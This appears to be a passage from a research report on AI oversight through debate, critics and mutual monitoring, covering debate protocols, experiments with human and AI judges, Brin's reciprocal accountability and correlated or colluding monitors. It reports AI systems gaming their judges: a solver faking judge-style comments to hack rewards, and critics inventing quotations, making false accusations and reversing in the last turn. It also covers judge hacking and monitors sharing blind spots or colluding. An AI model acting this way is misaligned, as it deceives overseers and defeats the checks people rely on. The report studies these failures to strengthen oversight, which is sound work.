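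These counts don't translate directly into human work, since a person deciding whether a contract clause is fair has to read far more than three bits. They also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the sum example, Bob knew which half was wrong because he had added up the numbers himself. Adding 1,024 numbers is easy, but no computer could add 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

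Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can build an "obfuscated argument". Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate with human debaters and judges.

For example, suppose the 1,024 numbers in the sum are now the answers to 1,024 hard problems. Alice found them with a method that makes rare mistakes she cannot trace, and one of her answers is wrong. Bob has a separate proof that the total must be even, but Alice's total is odd. He therefore knows that one of her half-sums is wrong, but he would have to solve hundreds of the problems again to find out which.

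Bob can only guess, and he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row, which he must do to reach the faulty answer. Otherwise the debate ends at a correct answer and the judge rules for Alice. Bob could present his proof instead, but if it is long, Alice can make the same complaint, that it must contain a mistake she can't locate.

Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a number from cryptography that is more than 600 digits long. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller factors without knowing what they are. A dishonest debater denies that it has any, and splits this claim into two parts, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but anyone who could always tell which could find the factors. Much of the world's encryption depends on such problems being hard.

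In an obfuscated argument, even the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater see the other's internal computations so that deliberate lies would be easy to discover, but here that access would reveal only that she is lying.

Barnes and Christiano concede that the RSA argument is unlikely to fool a well-advised judge, because the honest debater can explain that factoring is so hard that failing to find a factor proves little. But they also found a general method. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, then argues from it as though it were true. If she does this ten times, and the claims are independent, there is only about one chance in a thousand that all ten are true. She has probably acquired several false assumptions that support her false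 answer, without knowing which ones are false.

Barnes and Christiano could, as far as they could tell, build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments did not look clearly different. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and on the final claim the debaters disagreed about most, one was roughly 100% confident and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of such a claim, which is too much to expect of a person.

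Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a false one. This holds if the argument is short enough to search thoroughly, or if its conclusion would still hold despite a few mistakes. Later theorists have tried to make both conditions precise.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) covers arguments short enough for both debaters to work through. A debate is doubly efficient if honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less.

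The motivating example is a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. All parties first agree on a written procedure for checking it, with steps small enough for a person to judge. Alice carries out the procedure and commits herself to a result for each step. Bob carries it out too and challenges a step where their results differ. The judge decides whether Alice got that step right, given the earlier results it depends on. The amount of human work does not depend on the length of the contract.

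Under these conditions, an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a liar with unlimited power. The liar cannot hide a mistake because Bob has enough computing power to check every step. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also allow for judges whose answers to the same question vary, as long as the variation is random. The honest side then wins more often than not, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

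The debaters must be able to write out a complete chain of reasoning that a careful person could check, given enough time. According to the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this is often unrealistic. A model may reach a conclusion in a few steps by using concepts that people don't have, while the version in human terms is too long for even the model to write. Halving would avoid this by exploring only a small part of the long version, but it would also bring back obfuscated arguments.

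### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The same three researchers returned to the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, again divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each is true, instead of having to say which is false. Alice may then pick a claim and argue that his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and the debaters earn rewards in every round.

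If Alice can't tell which of her claims is false, she also can't show that Bob's estimates are wrong, so an obfuscated argument no longer gives her an advantage over him. For example, if one of her 100 claims is false, Bob might give each a 99% probability of being true. The proof relies on the cryptographic idea of computational indistinguishability, which means that no feasible calculation can tell two things apart.

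But a dishonest Bob could exploit the same rule. Suppose all 100 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. If he again puts each at 99%, his estimates are so close to correct that Alice will struggle to refute them. Yet if the claims are independent, the estimates imply only a 37% chance that all 100 are true, so Alice loses despite being honest. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts barely change the conclusion.

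*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on some question support her view, and says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob doesn't need to know which ones they are, because checking one of the 66 at random gives him about a one in four chance of catching a false claim.

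If Alice instead says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, one mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, she loses at once if he shows that her argument is this sensitive. The number ρ measures sensitivity, and is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50. The debaters agree on a limit for ρ in advance, and Bob's chance of picking a false claim in each round is at least 1/ρ.

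These chances multiply when the argument has several levels. If ρ is 4 at each of five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1 in 1,024) chance of catching a lying Alice. Repeating the debate about 3,070 times would catch her at least once with 95% probability. That is far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion final claims in an argument with 99 branches at each of five levels.

The guarantees are also stronger than those of the prover-estimator protocol, which hold only on average over many questions and allow Bob's winning strategy to depend on Alice's in complicated ways. In the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that the new protocol is "instance-optimal", meaning that for a given argument, no protocol that can only ask human judges questions and observe their answers could need substantially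 fewer answers.

This optimality result is discouraging because many important safety claims are sensitive. A program is secure only if none of its components has an exploitable hole. With 10,000 components, ρ is 10,000, and an honest engineer defending the program would lose under any reasonable limit. She would have to find a more robust argument, such as evidence that the system stays safe when some components fail. Li and colleagues suggest that better protocols might make more use of Bob's ability to solve the problem, or assume more about how human judgement works. They doubt that anyone could analyse human judgement as fully as theorists can analyse a program.

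### When the judge is wrong

All of these protocols depend on the judge answering the final question correctly, or at least making only random mistakes. Suppose that the judge in the earlier example, with the printed list of 1,024 numbers, always misreads one particular 47 as 97. Alice overstates the total by 50 and puts the whole error in that entry. Bob picks the half containing the error ten times in a row, which narrows the debate to that entry, but the judge reads it as 97 and rules for Alice.

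This judge reads 99.9% of the numbers correctly but still gets this debate wrong every time. A judge who misread each number one time in a thousand, at random, would be much safer, because asking again would usually correct the mistake. The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well debate will work, which depends on whether a liar can steer the debate towards questions that the judge reliably gets wrong.

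Voudouris and colleagues develop this objection in a 2026 paper. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, a failure known as judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, so training could produce it without any intention to deceive. For example, training could favour an argument that works only because of a judge's prejudice.

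Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2018. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and if Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's refutation may depend on facts that the judge rejects. The researchers thought debate would work if judges were good enough, but did not know whether people were. They suggested rewarding a debater who admits that a question is too hard to settle and can defend that view. This would help when the judge is confused, but not when the judge is confident and wrong.

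Voudouris and colleagues propose diverse juries as a remedy. If three judges each make mistakes 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. As with monitors, the benefit disappears if the judges all make the same mistakes, so a jury needs members with, for example, different training or political views. Even then, a liar could look for questions that most people get wrong, such as those where expert knowledge contradicts common sense. Juries also multiply the human work that debate is meant to save. Carro and colleagues' experiments with juries had mixed results.

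### What economists found about competing advocates

Economists had studied similar questions about courts, regulators and lobbyists long before anyone proposed AI debate. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed a decision-maker who relies on information from people with a stake in the decision. In their model, these people can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report.

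Competition is unnecessary if the decision-maker is sceptical enough and knows what information exists. Suppose each seller of a used car knows its quality on a scale of 1 to 10 and can prove it with a certificate. The owner of a 10 shows the certificate. A sceptical buyer then assumes that a car without one is at most a 9, so the owner of a 9 shows hers too, and so on down to the worst cars. But a buyer who doesn't know that certificates exist learns nothing from a seller's silence.

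Competition can protect such a naive buyer if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever she is about to make the wrong choice, someone who would lose by it must have the evidence to change her mind. Competition fails when nobody has an interest in revealing a fact. For example, two AI companies may publicise each other's faults, but if their models share a fault, neither may want customers to hear of it.

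The debate game creates opposed interests by making the payoffs zero-sum. It also drops the assumption that nobody can lie, and relies on the opponent to refute false statements instead. This fails against an obfuscated argument, because Bob has a strong incentive to refute the lie but lacks the evidence.

In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who would bother to find the evidence in the first place. Suppose a regulator asks one investigator to look for reasons for and against approving a drug, and pays her only if her report leads to a decision. Once she finds a strong reason against approval, she stops looking, because a strong reason in favour would cancel it out and lose her the payment. If the regulator instead pays one investigator to argue for approval and another to argue against it, both have a reason to keep searching. This supports paying rival critics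 to attack and defend an AI system, even if a single neutral expert could in principle do both jobs.

Advocates have drawbacks of their own. Each has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, so the decision-maker may not learn of it unless the opponent also finds it. Employing two investigators can also cost more than employing one.

The opponents must be reasonably well matched too. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Copies of one model start out equal, but a company and its critics usually don't. A company defending its model in court, for example, can pay for more experts and computing power than most of the people suing it, and it controls much of the evidence.

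## How debate has performed with human and AI judges

Researchers test whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie by staging debates about questions whose answers they already know and counting how often the judge picks the right answer. The results have depended heavily on what the judge could see, what she knew beforehand and whether she could check the debaters' claims.

### Hiding the story from the judge

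These experiments need a judge who knows less than the debaters, because a person overseeing a very capable AI system would be in that position. Many researchers create this gap by withholding a text from the judge. A talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design, in which the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and can show the judge certified quotations from it.

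To account for what judges already know or can guess, researchers compare their accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when they answer alone. They also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. Consultancy is meant to represent ordinary training on human ratings, where nobody argues against the model's answer.

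This version of consultancy may be unfairly weak, because an adviser may argue badly when it has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. Some later experiments use "open consultancy", in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and others found that debates of one or two turns on questions about stories did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and others found that debate worked better than consultancy when skilled people debated a story the judge couldn't see, but debates between GPT-4 models did not help. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others got good results with AI debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan's team also found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

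Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer that some of the earlier gains came from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked rather than from better checking. A judge who hasn't read the story can learn the answer from one well-chosen quotation, but someone overseeing an AI programmer can often read every line of the code and still not know whether it works.

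### People who began with the wrong idea

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate without hiding a text from the judges, who were members of the public with little knowledge of the subjects. There were ten specific questions on each of ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes.

Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that people had or had not built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. About half the judges in the sample chose the wrong one, as the researchers randomly removed responses from the larger group where the numbers were uneven. The judge then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded exploratory research and moved on after concluding that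 such flights weren't viable. The judge rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between the two positions, and answered again.

Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the debate on supersonic flight, one pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to decide whom to believe from the arguments and their own memories.

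The paper analyses 507 human decisions from five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 people. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests).

Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people who questioned a single adviser. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, a bigger increase than debate produced. This is dangerous in an overseer, who might approve a faulty system with more conviction than before.

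Debate produced a real but modest improvement. Accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and well short of what we would want from a safety inspector. Judges started low partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false general belief, and wrote the specific statements so that this belief would lead to the wrong answer. The low start was also partly luck, since the other groups had a similar mix of beliefs but began at about 50%. The 92 people in the main experiment therefore had unusually many mistakes to correct.

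In two of the other experiments, 232 people answered a question before and after reading a debate, then joined a group discussion. Among all 324 people, including the original 92, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after reading the debate. This ten-point gain is probably a better estimate of the benefit than the sixteen points found in the smaller sample.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less certain than it appears from each group's results alone. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of 92 and 80. The debate group gained about 19 points more, which is harder to attribute to chance, but it started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

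Debate helped most among judges who began with the wrong general belief, raising their accuracy from 20% to 44%, compared with a rise from 62% to 70% among the rest. Even so, most of those judges still chose the wrong answer after reading a debate in which a capable model had argued for the right one.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. In their test, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic, such as whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They scored 58.4% on the second question, compared with 50.6% on the first before reading the debate. But the corrected p-value is 1.0, and the 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% score runs from 49% to 67%, so the true benefit could be zero or large. Carro and colleagues note that this score was close to the 57.6%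 in the main experiment. The uncertainty about that comparison is even wider, from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the claim remains unproven.

### Combining several judges

The highest human score in the paper, 65.3%, up from an initial 45.8%, comes from weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more weight. The researchers simulated these votes afterwards by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and calculating how each group would have voted.

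The accuracy of simple majority voting rose from 43.1% to 62.5% in the same groups. Weighting votes by confidence therefore produced only two more correct groups out of 72, which is weak evidence that it is the better method. Even with weighted votes, groups in which most members began with the wrong general belief got only 44.4% right.

When judges discussed a debate with each other after reading it, their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence predicted accuracy better before the discussion. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or above after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. A developer could accept those verdicts and send the rest to experts, though one in four of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

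### AI judges on the same questions

A company checking answers in bulk would probably use a weaker AI model as the judge. Carro and colleagues had several such models judge their debates, with mixed results. The p-values in the table are adjusted for the number of tests.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (main experiment) | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
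| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Most of these models already knew most of the answers, presumably from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate and many chances to be misled. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy showed a statistically significant decline under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, but not after debate. Sonnet seems to have been too easily swayed by what it read, even when an opponent argued the other side. The small open model Gemma fared much worse and ended up guessing.

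The researchers also tried to make AI judges start out wrong by instructing them to hold a false general belief. Sonnet's accuracy then fell from 13% to 8% with debate but rose from 11% to 21% with consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with debate, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured how models handle conflicting instructions rather than how models revise beliefs.

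Having AI judges discuss a debate in panels did not reliably make them more accurate. When seven copies of Sonnet discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. When the seven judges were a mixture of different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had instructions to adopt different personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement. In panels of three Sonnets, a judge who alone held the right view gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view corrected it 18% of the time.

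### A critic for programs and puzzles

In May, Elasky and colleagues had found a clearer benefit for AI judges. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

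The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If three-quarters of the solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%, because it never catches a mistake. Macro-F1 is a sensible measure for an overseer, whose main job is to catch mistakes.

Debate improved the score for three of the five debater-judge pairs. The gain was 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. The larger pair of Qwen models also gained 14.0 points, but this fell to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, and they consider the lower figure more reliable. Plain accuracy also rose for these three pairs, by about 8 to 11 points. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. They rejected correct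 ones about as often as they did without debate.

The other two pairs, a smaller pair of Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, showed no benefit. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, and often just summarised the critic's objection.

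Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the critic's claims. They call this a hypothesis because five pairs are too few to establish a rule. There is some reason to doubt the second condition. On the three pairs that improved, the judges' scores were within three points of the critics', which would also happen if the judges had simply trusted a better-informed critic. The researchers measured checking only in verdicts that were correct, so the figures don't show how well these judges resist a critic who is wrong.

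Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so further argument rarely made a difference. In theory, however, debate works mainly through the exchange of replies. These problems may have been small enough that a single objection could point to the error. The result doesn't show whether replies would help with problems too large for that.

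### Why the two studies disagree

Carro and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy before and after a debate, while Elasky and colleagues compared judges who saw a debate with judges who heard only the proposer. The debates also gave the judges different kinds of help, so the different measures can't fully explain why the studies' results differed.

If a critic says a computer program fails when the input is zero, the judge can test the objection by working through that case. But a judge who reads that Concorde entered service in 1976 can only compare the claim with what she remembers, and a confident denial looks about as convincing.

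It also mattered that Elasky's critic could agree with the solution. It normally objected because it had assessed the solution as wrong, so the objection itself was evidence, even without a stated reason. Carro's debaters had to defend whichever statement the researchers assigned them, so the judge could learn nothing from the mere fact that one of them attacked a statement. Elasky's design is therefore closer to asking for a second opinion than to a contest between opponents, and is a weaker test of whether judges believe the truth over a lie.

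The judges also differed in how much they had to learn. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%, so the debater could tell the judge a great deal. Carro's AI judges already knew most of the answers, but the human judges did not. Both sets of results fit the idea that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and the judge can recognise it once they point it out. Nobody has tested this directly by giving human and AI judges the same questions and varying only what they know.

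### Helping people find bugs

A more immediate use for critics is to help human reviewers. Elasky and colleagues cite two earlier examples. In 2022, William Saunders and others showed that a model's written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and in 2024, Nat McAleese and others showed the same for model-written code. The critics also reported problems that didn't exist, so reviewers still had to check each objection, though that is usually easier than searching a whole program.

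Critics can also find faults in the tests used to grade models. While running debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues noticed that the debaters' arguments exposed mismatches between the written instructions and the tests that graded solutions. They used these mismatches to build a corrected version of the benchmark. A faulty test can penalise a model for following its instructions, and repeating the test would not reveal the mistake.

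### Training with a critic

The experiments above used finished models, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train them. An attempt in 2023 to train models to debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where they trained a model by having it debate itself. Their debaters still had to defend assigned answers, so the training could not teach a model to choose better ones.

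Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did let the model choose its answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one AI model scores another's work.) A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition mathematics problems as Alice and criticised her solutions as Bob. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and the players split the reward in proportion to the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

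When Alice trained without Bob, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy began to fall. She had learned reward hacking by inserting comments made to look like the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob as critic, Alice stopped impersonating the judge, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answers. The improvement is small, but Alice also kept her accuracy as training continued. This is valuable on tasks without an answer key, because developers couldn't see her accuracy falling and wouldn't know when to stop training.

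Rewards also overrode instructions in one experiment. The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, and Alice did so at first, even writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But correct answers won more often, so Alice soon learned in training to ignore the instruction. This is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call it a mild test. An instruction to misbehave is much easier to train away than a tendency a model acquired in training and learned to hide.

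The same pressure worked against Bob's honesty. The researchers' usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but he received more reward when the judge rejected Alice's work. Early in training he often conceded that she was right, and by the end he rarely did. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problem.

### Critics that learn to fool the judge

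In preliminary experiments without a length limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

Word limits were not enough when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and restricting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then made up quotations, falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge, but she also began using capital letters and making accusations.

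According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and others found a similar split in 2026, using easier mathematics problems and smaller models. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic also learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. In some debates, it first agreed with the solution, then argued against it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

A developer who only wants better solutions might tolerate a dishonest critic. Accountability requires honest criticism, because a regulator or a court would want to use the criticisms to learn what is wrong with a system. A critic that has learned to invent quotations would be unreliable for this purpose, even if training against it had improved the model.

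Rewarding the critic for the truth did not fully solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob, who learned to say accurately whether Alice was right but improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. This slow progress conflicts with a strong reading of premise 4, on which a debater who knows the truth should easily get it across. The difficulty could be greater on questions of policy or research strategy, which have no final answer that a judge can work out for herself.

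It is also unclear how much training the critic needs, if any. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this more cheaply by imitating training instead of running it. For each of 28 problems in coding, mathematics and logic, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. The group then selected the solutions and criticisms that did best with the judge. On the coding problems, selecting solutions without a critic favoured answers that looked convincing but were wrong. Adding a critic removed this effect, and selecting the most effective criticisms made no significant further difference.

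In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that were not trained alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic. The most likely explanation is that picking the best of 10 or 20 attempts gives the solver much less chance to discover what the critic misses than a full training run does. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that training the critic might matter in a full training run. If so, developers could not rely on an off-the-shelf critic for long training runs. They would have to train one alongside each new model and restrict it well enough to keep it from learning to deceive the judge.

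## AI systems as monitors of one another

A critic trained alongside the model it criticises may come to share that model's weaknesses. Premise 5 of the argument is that AI critics don't share the same blind spots and don't collude, which are separate requirements. Correlated error is the tendency of different monitors to miss the same faults, and it can occur without any contact between them. For example, two models that learned the same false statistic from the web will both approve an answer that repeats it. Systems that are supposed to check one another collude when they coordinate against the interests of the people relying on those checks. Keeping two monitors from communicating makes collusion harder, but it doesn't correct mistakes they both learned in training.

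### David Brin's reciprocal accountability

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has long argued that AI systems should police one another, a principle he calls reciprocal accountability. In an early statement that the Foresight Institute quotes, he begins by saying that people are bad at noticing their own delusions. No method that a mind applies to itself has cured this, he says, but people can force one another to notice. Courts, markets and science use this by setting lawyers, companies and experts against one another.

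Brin applied the idea to current AI in 2023, in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He expects that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, so he wants to give them a reason to do it. Each of the most capable systems would be a separate individual with a registered name and a "soul kernel", a small identifying part that stays in a specific piece of hardware, though the system could do most of its work elsewhere. Customers and rival systems could query the kernel to confirm which system they were dealing with, and could refuse to deal with a system that had none. Less capable systems would need a registered one to vouch for them.

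These individuals, all roughly equal in strength, would compete to earn rewards such as extra memory or processing power by exposing their rivals' misconduct. By March 2026 Brin was calling for a unique digital licence for every AI agent and for "white hat" AI systems to fight malicious ones, according to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026).

The proposal has two attractions. People wouldn't have to define every kind of misconduct in advance, because rival AI systems could report whatever looked wrong. The monitors would also improve along with the systems they watched, whereas human inspectors would fall behind.

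### What the rivalry depends on

Brin states some of the conditions for this himself. Others follow from his comparison with courts and markets.

- Separate identities: a system can't escape blame by copying itself or using another system's name.
- Comparable strength: no system is so capable that the others can't catch it or are afraid to report it.
- Diversity: the systems differ enough to notice different faults. Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, asks for a variety of "types, designs and minds" in open and fair competition.
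- Rewards: the systems gain more from reporting misconduct than from keeping quiet or joining in.
- A referee: somebody can tell a true accusation from a false one.
- Consequences: people can understand a report well enough to act on it, and have the power to do so.

Some of these conditions conflict. Rewarding good reports with processing power makes the best informant stronger than its rivals. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, suggests letting systems that grow and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, and admits that this part could be tricky. Splitting would keep the competitors similar in size, but if the offspring were near-copies of their parent, they would also have its blind spots.

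The largest gap is the referee, because the WIRED essay leaves open what the courts for AI systems would look like. In a human court, opposing lawyers argue the case, but a judge who works for neither of them decides it, and the state enforces the decision. Without a competent referee, a false accusation is rewarded as much as a true one. A model can quickly learn this, as the maths critic did when it began inventing quotations to persuade a weak judge. If people can't follow the accusations, the referee will have to be another AI system, and everyone will need a reason to trust that one too.

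This may be less of a problem for misconduct that is hard to find but easy to confirm. An informant might search a million log entries and point to the one in which a rival used a stolen password. A person could check that entry in a minute, but would find it much harder to judge an accusation that a rival's research plan is subtly designed to fail.

Brin relies mainly on people, institutions and other AI systems to enforce accountability by refusing to do business with a system that has lost its reputation. He thinks this could happen faster than a parliament could pass a law. The threat only works on a system that needs customers, so it would have little effect on an unreleased model used inside the company that built it.

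### Five monitors with one blind spot

Monitors can lose most of their combined value even when they share only a few of their mistakes. Suppose five AI monitors check the same work and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given fault is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of fault absent from all their training data. All five then miss the same 2% of faults, so at least one fault in 50 gets past them, about 2,000 times as many as before. Two independent monitors would do better, letting through only one in 100. Fifty monitors with the common cause would do no better than five, because they would all miss the same 2%.

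These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured how often real models make the same mistakes. The measurement has to account for accuracy, because two good models will agree most of the time simply by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues developed a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. They found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable.

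Goel and colleagues also found that models grading other models' answers favoured those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how good those models were. A model that makes a particular mistake is unlikely to mark it as wrong. When the researchers used a weaker model's answers to train a stronger one, the training helped more if the two models had learned different things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), covered more than 350 models and reached a similar conclusion. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from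 different companies.

Both studies relied largely on test questions with known answers, and the models they tested are now old. Neither study shows how often several monitors would overlook the same act of sabotage. Still, they give a company good reason not to assume that five leading models will provide five independent opinions. A weaker but different monitor may be the better choice. Suppose a company's first monitor misses 10% of faults. If it adds an equally good monitor that shares four-fifths of the first one's misses, 8% of faults still go undetected. If it instead adds a worse monitor that misses 30% of faults, but independently of the first, only 3% go undetected.

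### Making collusion a losing strategy

Diversity is also central to the case that developers can prevent collusion. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people wrongly assume that very capable AI must take the form of minds with plans of their own. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead describes it as a collection of services that carry out particular tasks. He developed the argument about collusion further in a 2022 essay, *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from a section of the 2019 report, discusses what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system.

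His answer is that collusion becomes harder as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles. Suppose a developer asks ten systems to find faults in the software that controls a power station. The systems have had different training, can't exchange messages, don't remember earlier jobs, and earn rewards for finding faults that the others missed. To hide a particular fault, all ten would have to ignore it without coordinating, and each would have to expect the other nine to do the same. A single honest report would expose the fault, and the others would lose their rewards.

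The argument is persuasive for systems that developers build and use in this way. But many customers want agents that remember what they did yesterday, exchange messages and work together for days. The argument is also weaker for small groups. The two debaters in AI debate, for example, are often copies of one model, and each needs only the other to keep quiet.

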